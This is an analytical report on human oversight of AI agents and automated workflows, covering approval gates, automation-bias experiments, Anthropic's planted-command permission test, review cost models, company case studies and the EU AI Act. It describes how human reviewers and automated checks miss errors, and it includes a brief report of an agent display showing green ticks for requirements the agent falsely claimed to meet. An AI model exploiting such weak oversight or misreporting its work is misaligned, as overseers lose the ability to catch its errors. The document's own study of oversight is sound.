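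Workflows that never act on anything outside themselves have less need for an approval gate. Among the 4,268 templates with a path to an outside action, the human-gated share is still very low, at 3.9% compared with 2.8% of all templates.

Tang and colleagues' method may have missed some approval gates. It required a special approval block or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval", and ignored general words such as "review" and "manual", which often describe the task rather than a person's involvement. This avoids false positives but can miss a gate that the designer named differently. The method also stopped after six steps, so it would miss an approval that led to an action on the seventh.

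The researchers checked 200 templates by hand and report that the program had traced the paths correctly. If those templates were a random sample, only about five or six would have been human-gated, too few to show how many gates the method misses. Even if the method found only a third of human-gated templates, their share would still be below 10%.

Outside actions include emails to customers, but also low-risk steps such as adding a row to the owner's spreadsheet or posting a news summary in the owner's Slack channel. Few people would want to approve each of those steps, so leaving out the gate is often reasonable.

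One template that does have a gate is "Production AI Playbook: Human Oversight". Someone submits a form, a model writes content based on it, and the workflow asks for approval by Slack or email. If the reviewer approves, the workflow publishes the content, and if the reviewer rejects it, a separate path handles the rejection. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. This last path is easy to forget, but without it requests may wait forever or, worse, the workflow may treat a missing reply as approval.

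### An invoice workflow that checks form but not content

Another template tracks invoice payments and has more checks than most. A user uploads an invoice to Slack, optical character recognition (OCR) software turns it into text, and a Claude model extracts details such as the supplier, the total and the amount due.

Code then removes stray formatting from the model's answer, finds the structured data and puts the numbers into a standard form. It looks for duplicates among the uploaded invoices and compares the rest with the records in a database. The next step depends on the result. In unclear cases, the workflow sends a Slack message and waits for a person to mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or to archive it.

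These checks catch an answer in the wrong format, a repeated invoice or a conflict with an existing record. However, Tang and colleagues point out that none of them fully compares the extracted details with the invoice itself. If an invoice is for 1,500 dollars but the OCR software reads 7,500, the model receives 7,500 and copies that number accurately. The number is in the right format and, if the invoice is new, doesn't conflict with any existing record. The workflow would store the wrong amount without anyone reviewing it.

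A wrong value can also weaken later checks. If the software misreads the supplier's name, the check for duplicates may miss an invoice that is already in the database, and the workflow may then treat the duplicate as new.

The designer could add a check on the content, such as whether the items and the tax add up to the total. This would catch many misread amounts, much as the clerk in Suchman's accounting office noticed that the tax was too high for a single item. It wouldn't catch a wrong supplier or a misread due date. For those, someone or something has to look at the original invoice. The human review in this template helps only if the reviewer opens the invoice, and only for cases that the workflow has flagged as unclear.

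### Products that run unattended

n8n is also one of 13 enterprise workflow products in a survey of the market. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They relied on public information and on correspondence with the developers, only four of whom made substantial comments. In a typical enterprise product, the customer builds a workflow on the screen and places models or agents inside its steps. The count of 13 is slightly loose, since the AI Agent Index website includes Browser Use, which the paper discusses as a browser agent.

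Staufer and colleagues rated each product's autonomy on the scale by Feng and colleagues, which runs from level 1, where the user operates the system, to level 5, where the user only observes. The enterprise products are at level 1 or 2 while a customer is designing a workflow, but often reach levels 3 to 5 once the customer deploys it. Six of them can run a task from start to finish without human involvement when an email arrives or a record changes: Glean, Google's Gemini Enterprise, IBM's watsonx, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI's AgentKit.

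This is less surprising than it may seem, because the two ratings describe different activities. A person builds the workflow at design time, often with an AI assistant's help, and the finished workflow runs after deployment. People automate tasks so that they can make the decisions beforehand and let the system run without them. The scale measures how much the user is involved, so a high rating doesn't show that the model chooses its own steps.

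People have most of their influence before the workflow runs, and a setting they chose at the start may not apply later. In HubSpot's Breeze product, for example, when a customer creates an agent, its actions require approval by default. But an agent that starts automatically after a change in the data can run in the background without approval. The approval requirement would be most useful in these runs because nobody is watching them.

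Stopping a workflow can be difficult too. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent in HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx or n8n, though an undocumented one may exist. On some enterprise platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

The ratings describe the most capable agent a customer could easily set up, not what customers actually do. A shop could build its refund workflow in n8n and still have a manager approve every payment. The index shows that these products allow unattended runs, but not how common such runs are.

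### Why the survey and the templates disagree

The survey and the template study looked at different kinds of workflow. The developers in the survey were responsible for systems with real users, and many worked for companies that would suffer the consequences of a mistake. The templates include tutorials, demonstrations and starting points for other people's projects. Someone who publishes a template for answering email doesn't know who in the reader's company should approve the replies, and may leave out the approval step. Readers can add one before they use the template, or connect the template to their customers' mail as it is. Tang and colleagues couldn't tell what readers did, because a template doesn't record its later use.

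The studies also used different definitions of human involvement. The survey counted any input the system requires from its user, including a customer's next question. The template study counted only approval steps that come between a model's output and an outside action.

The template study also misses people who check output outside the workflow. One n8n template checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts new messages and saves replies as drafts. The account's owner has to open and send each draft, so a person approves every reply. The workflow file contains no approval block because this step happens in Gmail. The agent that writes bug reports for engineers works the same way. More than half of the systems in the survey serve a company's own employees, who can often check the output before they act on it.

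The table compares how the two studies would treat three designs. The survey column gives the answer that a developer would probably choose.

| Design | Steps before user input (survey) | Class (template study) | What an employee or owner checks beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bot that answers customers on a messaging service | Ten or fewer | Direct | Nothing |
| The Gmail template that saves drafts | Ten or fewer | Not human-gated | Every reply |
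| The refund workflow | Ten or fewer | Human-gated | Refunds over 100 dollars |

All three designs would count toward the survey's 68%, although one has no oversight before the answer goes out. The template study would label the refund workflow as human-gated even though most of its cases go unchecked. It would not give the Gmail template that label, even though the owner checks everything.

Some of the disagreement is probably still real. A large company with engineers and a compliance department is more likely to plan for human review than someone who builds a workflow in an afternoon. The shop in the refund example has more in common with n8n's users than with most of the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed. Such a shop would be taking a risk if it assumed that human review is standard because developers at large companies report it.

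Logs from working systems could show how often people check an output before it takes effect, if they recorded each output, whether anyone opened it, and whether that person changed it. Pan and colleagues say they are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems. Such audits would also need data from the mail program or the bug tracker, because the workflow's own log would record every Gmail draft as a finished task whether or not the owner read it before sending.

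## Whether people catch the errors sent to them

A mail program can record that the account owner opened a draft before sending it, but not whether she noticed its errors. Experiments with planted errors can measure this, and in most of them reviewers missed more than half of the errors.

### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They attributed the bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

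*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a manager approves a $240 refund for a coffee machine that the customer dropped. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a supervisor looks only at flagged cases and never sees the wrongful refusals. An approval gate mainly exposes people to errors of commission.

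*Augmentation or erosion* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

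### How many errors reviewers catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembles an approval gate. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%), according to the medical reference service Epocrates, but only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Some physicians therefore edited a faulty draft and still left the error in, so a log of edits would overstate how well they had checked. Nineteen of the 20 physicians sent at least one reply with an error, Medical Economics reports, yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

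Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group correct suggestions and the other group suggestions with serious errors. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scored significantly lower. Correct suggestions may have helped the first group, which could explain part of the gap. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the level without AI.

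In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people using a coding agent on six short programming tasks to find out where checking fails. Two of the tasks had silent errors, meaning that the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39%).

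In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases included targeted checks that produced evidence that could expose the error. Participants misread that evidence in five of those 35.

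Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained. Asking a shop's manager how sure she is therefore reveals little about whether she caught the error. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

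People also catch large errors more often than small ones. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check AI ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when four points off. In the programming experiment, the share fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A manager may likewise notice a refund for the wrong product and miss one for damage that the warranty excludes.

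### What a long run of correct outputs does

Most requests that reach an approval gate are sound, so a manager may approve dozens before a wrong one arrives. The largest test of whether people catch the wrong one used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked developers by default for permission before running commands or changing files. In the test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

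Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized where in the session the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

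The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Adding the testers would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A designer who puts a manager after an automated check can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the two separate rates, because the errors that pass the check may also be the ones people find hardest to see.

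Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people careful for only a short time. However, the 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

### How often people approve requests

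Developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's data on real use. Anthropic called this problem "approval fatigue" in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. About half of active command-line users have also written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

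The test with planted commands is better evidence of whether developers pay attention than the 97% approval rate, which could be high because most of the commands are harmless. But developers reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but doing so shows at least some engagement.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that users approve changes to the terms of delegation instead of single actions. A workflow agent's plan is already in its code, so the equivalent would be for the manager to approve changes to the workflow, such as a new refund category, and to see fewer individual payments.

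The coding figures may not apply to office work. A developer can face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, each interrupting her own project, but she can often undo a change to a file. A shop manager might see ten refund requests a day but can't easily get the money back.

Data from medicine look different. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the many that nobody answered, so the professionals did not necessarily judge the unused drafts to be wrong. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that use was low in real pilots and that clinicians had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. Some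 of this editing may have been for length, since the drafts tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies, and someone who shortens a draft may still miss a wrong dose.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, reports a more encouraging result. Physicians' notes showed no detectable difference whether or not a chatbot had prepared the case, which the researchers take as evidence that physicians didn't simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The comparison didn't use planted errors, though, so it doesn't measure how many errors the physicians would have caught.

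### Time pressure, explanations and displayed confidence

The evidence on time pressure is limited. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, regular users of AI said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. In the experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. That doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because correcting an error also takes time. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's first suggestion when they had less time to decide.

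Explanations can make people worse at catching errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. In one, 12 people judged the agent's answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough.

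People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A refund manager could easily make this mistake, because "read the message, found the order, checked the policy" sounds like a sensible process even when the model misread the message.

For the final study, the researchers combined the better features in a new display and tested it on 12 other people. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, their confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false, which may explain the extra confidence.

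Explanations are more useful when they make checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the output took little effort compared with doing the task alone. In the refund workflow, the approval request could show the customer's own sentence about the damage next to the model's summary. A manager would then quickly see that the model had shortened "I dropped it and the lid cracked" to "cracked lid".

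*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that displayed confidence helped in a trial with 72 physicians. They assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

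The trial can't show which of the two additions helped, and its score measures diagnostic reasoning, not the share of errors caught. Unlike the green ticks, the lights came from three other models rather than from the system under review. Showing a shop manager only the confidence of the model in step 3 would be closer to the ticks.

### The escalation rule with an imperfect reviewer

In its basic form, the escalation rule assumes that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Suppose she catches only a share r of the errors. With q as the chance of an error, L as the loss and c as the cost of a review, the review prevents an expected loss of q × r × L, so it is worthwhile when

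q × r × L > c, or equivalently q > c / (r × L).

For the refund workflow, c is $4 and L is $80. If the manager catches 80% of errors, the threshold rises from 5% to 4 / (0.8 × 80) = 6.25%. The table shows the thresholds for the catch rates from the experiments, using the same two costs. These thresholds are only illustrations, because refund decisions may be easier or harder to check than the tasks in the experiments.

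| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Review is worthwhile above this chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 5% |
| Manager in the example | 80% | 6.25% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 54% | 9.2% |
| *EduPanel* | 44% | 11.4% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 12.7% |
| Biro and colleagues | 25–35% | 14–20% |
| Anthropic | 13.6% | 37% |

Reviewers also reject correct decisions. Suppose the manager wrongly rejects 10% of correct refunds, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with correct ratings, and each wrongful rejection costs the shop 20 dollars. The rule then becomes 64q − 2(1 − q) > 4, which puts the threshold for q at about 9%.

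A manager who opens the customer's message will catch more errors than one who reads only the summary, but the review will take longer and cost more. If a 4-dollar review catches 40% of errors and an 8-dollar review catches 80%, both break even when the chance of error is 12.5%. When the chance is one in three, the careful review saves about 13 dollars after its own cost, and the quick one saves about 7.

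Suppose 79 of 1,000 refund decisions are wrong. The workflow picks out 150 risky cases, which contain 50 of the errors, and the manager catches 80% of those errors. She stops 40 and leaves 39. If she has to review all 1,000 decisions, she gets tired and catches only 60% of the errors, which leaves about 32.

The extra 850 reviews cost 3,400 dollars and prevent about seven more errors, which saves about 560 dollars at 80 dollars per error. Including the cost of the errors that remain, selective review costs 3,720 dollars in total and full review about 6,560. Reviewing nothing would cost 6,320 dollars, slightly less than reviewing everything.

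The main reason for this is the low error rate in the other 850 cases, not fatigue. Those cases contain only 29 errors, a rate of 3.4%, well below the 6.25% threshold. Even if the manager caught 80% of errors in all 1,000 cases, the full review would cost about 5,280 dollars.

If a mistake cost the shop 500 dollars instead of 80, the full review would be cheaper than the selective one. The result also depends on the manager's attention, since reviewing the 150 risky cases saves money only if she catches more than 15% of their errors. If she caught errors at the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's study, she would catch slightly too few.

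### Short requests and written reasons

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear. Its example is CodeBuddy, the coding agent of the Chinese technology company Tencent, which explains complex commands in plain language and mentions side effects. For example, its explanation might be that a command copies a database without changing the original.

This advice is sensible, but the studies of Magentic-UI suggest that better presentation mainly saves time. Shortening a request can also remove the detail that shows the error. A manager can approve "Refund 240 dollars, faulty machine, low risk" in two seconds, but can't tell from it whether the machine is faulty. The request should include the customer's words and the relevant rule, and state the risk as something to check, such as "the customer may have caused the damage".

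The written reason that IMDA suggests for high-risk actions is meant to make the approver think, and it should be required for approvals as well as rejections. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than people without this requirement. A manager who must write a paragraph to reject a refund, but only click to approve one, has the same incentive to approve. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect in the experiment.

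Requiring a reason for approvals too removes that imbalance, but people can write a reason without checking anything. The participants who judged Magentic-UI's answers had to explain every verdict, and many justified a wrong verdict by saying the steps seemed logical. They wrote their explanations after deciding, which may have been too late to help. To answer a more specific question, such as "What does the customer say caused the damage?", the manager would at least have to open the message.

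The manager could also decide before she sees the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It means doing the work twice, so a shop could reserve it for expensive claims or a small random sample.

### Planted errors and rotation

A shop can measure how often its manager catches errors by planting some, such as an old, clearly ineligible claim labeled "refund due" and placed among the day's requests. The code must block the payment whatever the manager answers. Anthropic's study took a similar precaution, changing only the text that testers saw and never running the dangerous command.

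Estimating the manager's catch rate reliably requires a fair number of planted errors. If she catches 16 of 20, her measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could easily be 18 points higher or lower. With 100 planted errors, the margin is about eight points. The planted errors also need to resemble the workflow's real ones, because a manager who spots a 9,000-dollar kettle may still miss a plausible claim for the wrong order.

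Telling people what they missed may improve their checking. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted what they found better. Practice could explain some of the gain. One participant said seeing his results had made him suspect a trap, and suspicion might wear off in an ordinary job unless the tests continue.

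There is less evidence for rotation. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that shorter sessions could help, but the study didn't test whether a new reviewer would bring the rate back up to 17%, which would still be poor. Rotation could also mean that the manager spends part of the week deciding ordinary refunds herself, without the model's answer. That would give her some of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators lose when a machine does the routine work.

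The choice of reviewer may matter as much as the schedule. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors did, and sceptics caught errors more reliably. A company that assigns approvals to whoever is most enthusiastic about the new system may be picking the wrong person.

### Reading override rates and response times

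IMDA suggests that organisations track how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that people approve everything without looking, or that the workflow makes few mistakes.

If a workflow gets a share p of requests wrong, and the manager catches a share r of those errors and never rejects a sound request, the override rate is p × r. A workflow that is wrong 3% of the time, with a manager who catches every error, has an override rate of 3%. So does a workflow that is wrong 15% of the time, with a manager who catches a fifth of the errors. Out of 1,000 requests, the first manager lets no errors through and the second lets through 120.

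Planted errors can distinguish the two managers, because the first will reject nearly all of them and the second only about a fifth. A supervisor can also recheck a sample of approved requests. Among 50 approvals, she should find about six errors for the second manager and none for the first. She must check the requests against the customers' messages without knowing what the manager decided, or she may repeat the manager's mistakes.

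A change in the override rate is ambiguous too. If the rate halves after a model update, the new model may be better, or its errors may be harder to see. A manager who knows that head office watches for low rates can also raise the rate by rejecting a few valid refunds each week.

Short response times are more informative than long ones. A manager who approves a refund in two seconds can't have opened the customer's message. A long response time is much weaker evidence that she read it, since the request may have sat on the screen while she was at lunch. Counting clicks doesn't solve this, because careful reading involves few clicks. In the programming experiment, participants weren't typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent error, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't.

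IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. The comparison is fair only if requests are assigned at random, since a manager who handles electronics may see more doubtful claims than one who handles towels. A reviewer who stands out may also be more careful than the others. If four managers each reject 1% of requests and a fifth rejects 7%, the fifth may be too strict or may be the only one reading the messages.

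## Reports from organisations, and the rules they work under

IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers overrule an agent. Three companies that contributed case studies to its framework don't report that figure, but their accounts show where they put people and why.

The companies are reporting on themselves, and two of them sell the kind of system they describe. When Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, launched the framework, it asked for cases that "demonstrate how agentic AI can be responsibly deployed" (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), so a company whose approval gate had let a serious mistake through had little reason to reply.

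### IT tickets in three tiers

Dayos makes software that automates office work. According to IMDA, the company replaced its own help desk system with an agent that reads every internal IT request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

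| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the employee who asked is satisfied | A reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix | An engineer, before anything changes |
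| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing | People do the work themselves |

The three questions cover most of the escalation rule. Severity and reversibility determine the loss L, and the feasibility of review is roughly the cost c. They leave out q, the chance that the agent gets that type of ticket wrong. The agent records a confidence score for each Tier 1 action, but IMDA mentions the score only as something for the auditor to read.

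The tiers are fixed in advance, but something still has to identify each ticket's type. Suppose an employee writes that he can't open the payroll folder. That could be an access request, which the agent handles without an engineer, or a change to permissions, which it isn't allowed to make. IMDA doesn't explain how Dayos separates the two. If the agent grants access when it shouldn't, the employee will still confirm that the problem is solved, so his confirmation doesn't protect against this kind of error.

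Dayos accepts audits after the fact in Tier 1 because it considers every action there reversible. An engineer can withdraw access to a folder, but the employee will still know the salaries he read in the days before the audit.

Dayos says the change saved 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees. IMDA's account doesn't give the number of tickets, the share the agent got wrong, the size of the audits or how often engineers rejected a proposed fix, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the boundaries between the tiers are in the right place.

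### Source-of-wealth memos at a private bank

Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos that explain how a client became rich. Banks need such memos to guard against money laundering. The system reads tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then drafts the memo according to the bank's guidelines.

Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting information, drafting or checking, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. People review the work at critical points, including after the system assesses the financial documents. Designated reviewers validate and approve the final memo. The agents don't decide whether to accept a client or how risky the client is.

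The review in the middle is a good idea. Suppose a client received 150,000 dollars in dividends and the model reads the figure as 1.5 million. A reviewer who sees the extracted figure beside the dividend statement can spot the mistake in seconds. If nobody looks until the memo is finished, the wrong figure may have become part of a coherent story about a successful investor, and the reviewer has to trace it back through several pages.

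Either review could miss a document that the system ignored. The reviewer has to go through the client's papers to notice that the memo leaves out the sale of a house, and that is much of the work the bank wanted to save. OCBC says it wants more consistent and complete analysis and less manual effort. IMDA reports no results for these aims, and no figures on how often reviewers correct a draft or how many errors they miss.

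### Shortlists in recruitment

X0PA sells recruitment software whose agents score and rank candidates, and some of the agents also conduct interviews. Recruiters and hiring managers still decide whom to shortlist and select, because these decisions have serious consequences for the candidates. The software shows them the scores and the reasons for the ranking, and lets them override the agents' recommendations.

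It also trains them to expect specific errors. The agents may misread an unusual career, such as that of an accountant who first spent ten years at sea. They may also assess people with little recorded history less reliably, or miss aspects of how someone communicates in an interview. This training is more useful than a general warning about AI because it tells recruiters which cases to look out for.

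The recruiter has to see that candidate first, though. If 200 people apply and she reads the top 30, a candidate wrongly ranked 140th is dropped without anyone deciding to reject him, even though she approved the shortlist and the checkpoint worked as designed. Reading ten applications picked at random from the other 170 would give her some idea of what the ranking misses.

X0PA uses recruiters' feedback to improve the system, but this has the same weakness, because recruiters can correct scores only for candidates whose applications they have read. IMDA's account doesn't give override rates or error rates, or compare how the agents rank different groups of people.

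### Checking what goes in

People can also check a model's input. Stability Solutions, a company that records data on blockchains, has an agent called Howard that answers outsiders' questions about the company. Employees vet each outside message before Howard receives it, and remove attempts to manipulate the agent or extract trade secrets. Stability expects to drop this check as the agent improves. This check addresses injected text, but it would cost far too much for a shop with thousands of customer emails.

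The compliance company Cyber Sierra has an agent that fills in long security questionnaires from a client's policies, certificates and past answers. During early development, the agent gave wrong answers because it relied on expired versions of documents, or on old questionnaires that had used them, a problem that vetting messages would not have solved.

The error came from the documents the model received. A checker that compares an answer with the retrieved document will approve an answer that matches last year's certificate. Cyber Sierra therefore labelled the documents with versions and expiry dates, so that code could select only the current ones.

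The company says the agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a financial institution in Hong Kong. These questionnaires usually have hundreds of questions. If the 15 minutes include any human review, the reviewer can't have read much.

### Why Salesforce added fixed steps

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform that companies use to build agents for customer service and other work. In October 2025 it introduced Agent Script, a scripting language for the platform (Salesforce, 2025), and in February 2026 it made the new version generally available.

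In the earlier version, the model made every decision, from interpreting the request to choosing the next action. The model's choice of steps caused the problems that Salesforce describes in its guide for software architects. The same request could take different routes on different days, and agents forgot information that users had already given and sent them back to steps they had finished.

A Salesforce executive told Salesforce Ben, a trade site, that 90% consistency isn't good enough in finance or healthcare. Scripts do improve consistency, but a workflow can be consistently wrong, for example by refusing every request for an exchange. In the new version, a model may still decide which specialised part of the agent receives a request, so requests can still take the wrong branch. Salesforce, which sells the product, gives no failure rates for either version.

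Its guide more openly describes mistakes designers can make with the new tools. If an action shows its result directly to the user, the platform skips any steps after the model's turn. If a designer puts a compliance check there, it will appear in the script but won't run. The error is then in the fixed part of the system, and the model may have done everything right.

The guide's main example is a bank transfer. Code checks the accounts, the amount and the transfer limit, and the model can't use the transfer tool until the checks succeed. If the amount is over the limit, the model offers the customer three options: transfer the maximum, split the sum into several transfers, or contact support. Only contacting support involves a person. If the bank set the limit so that someone would look at large transfers, the option to split the sum shows customers how to avoid that review. The shop that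 pays three separate 90-dollar refunds has the same gap, although it doesn't suggest splitting to customers.

In *The "Intern" in the Machine*, Salesforce also describes a failure in its own customer service. The company told an agent to be helpful, and the agent began recommending competitors' software. The company then banned it from mentioning any other company's product. After that, the agent couldn't help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned.

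The first failure was in the model's output. The second was in the rule, because its designers hadn't thought about customers' ordinary questions about other software. Salesforce replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee, which leaves the judgment to the model. This is an odd example for an article in favour of scripts, but it is useful because people observed the agent's conversations and repaired the system twice. Approving single replies would not have repaired the system. Salesforce doesn't report how many customers got the bad advice or how long the agent gave it.

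### What happened at Klarna

Klarna, a "buy now, pay later" lender, is the best-known case of a company that went back to human agents. It had claimed that its AI assistant did the work of 700 employees, and it had paused hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that giving too much weight to cost had lowered quality (Fortune, 2025).

This doesn't prove that AI customer service failed, although people often cite it as proof. Siemiatkowski denied that Klarna was reversing its position on AI (Mousicos, 2025, *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*), and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "still AI-first". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which employees log in from home when they want to work. Siemiatkowski hoped this group would eventually replace a few thousand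 outsourced human agents, so part of the change was from one group of human workers to another.

It is unknown whether the fault lay in a fixed step, a branch, the model's answers or the human agents who took over difficult cases. The assistant may have given wrong answers, or correct ones that customers found unhelpful. Siemiatkowski blamed only the way the company had judged the work. A company that judges the work by the number of closed conversations and their cost will count a polite but mistaken refusal as a success.

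Siemiatkowski also said that customers should always be able to reach a person. Because this kind of escalation doesn't depend on the model's confidence, it can work even when the model is confidently wrong, but only if the customer notices the mistake and wants it corrected.

### What EU law requires

For some systems, the law sets requirements for human oversight, so an organisation can't decide on it by comparing costs. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. *Article 14*, which the European Commission has published online as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

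The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Some existing products may need changes to allow this, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent in three of the enterprise platforms they examined. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

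Article 14 makes no exception for accurate systems, so a recruitment system that was right 99.9% of the time would still need people who could overrule it. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so monitoring and sampling may be enough in some cases.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 16% of false matches get past both. Two people looking at the same blurred picture will probably miss more, because their mistakes are less likely to be independent.

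Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. The experiments on reviewers give little reason to think awareness is enough, since even physicians trained in AI reasoned worse after wrong suggestions. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could train its reviewers, give them the power to overrule the system, and still have them miss most mistakes.

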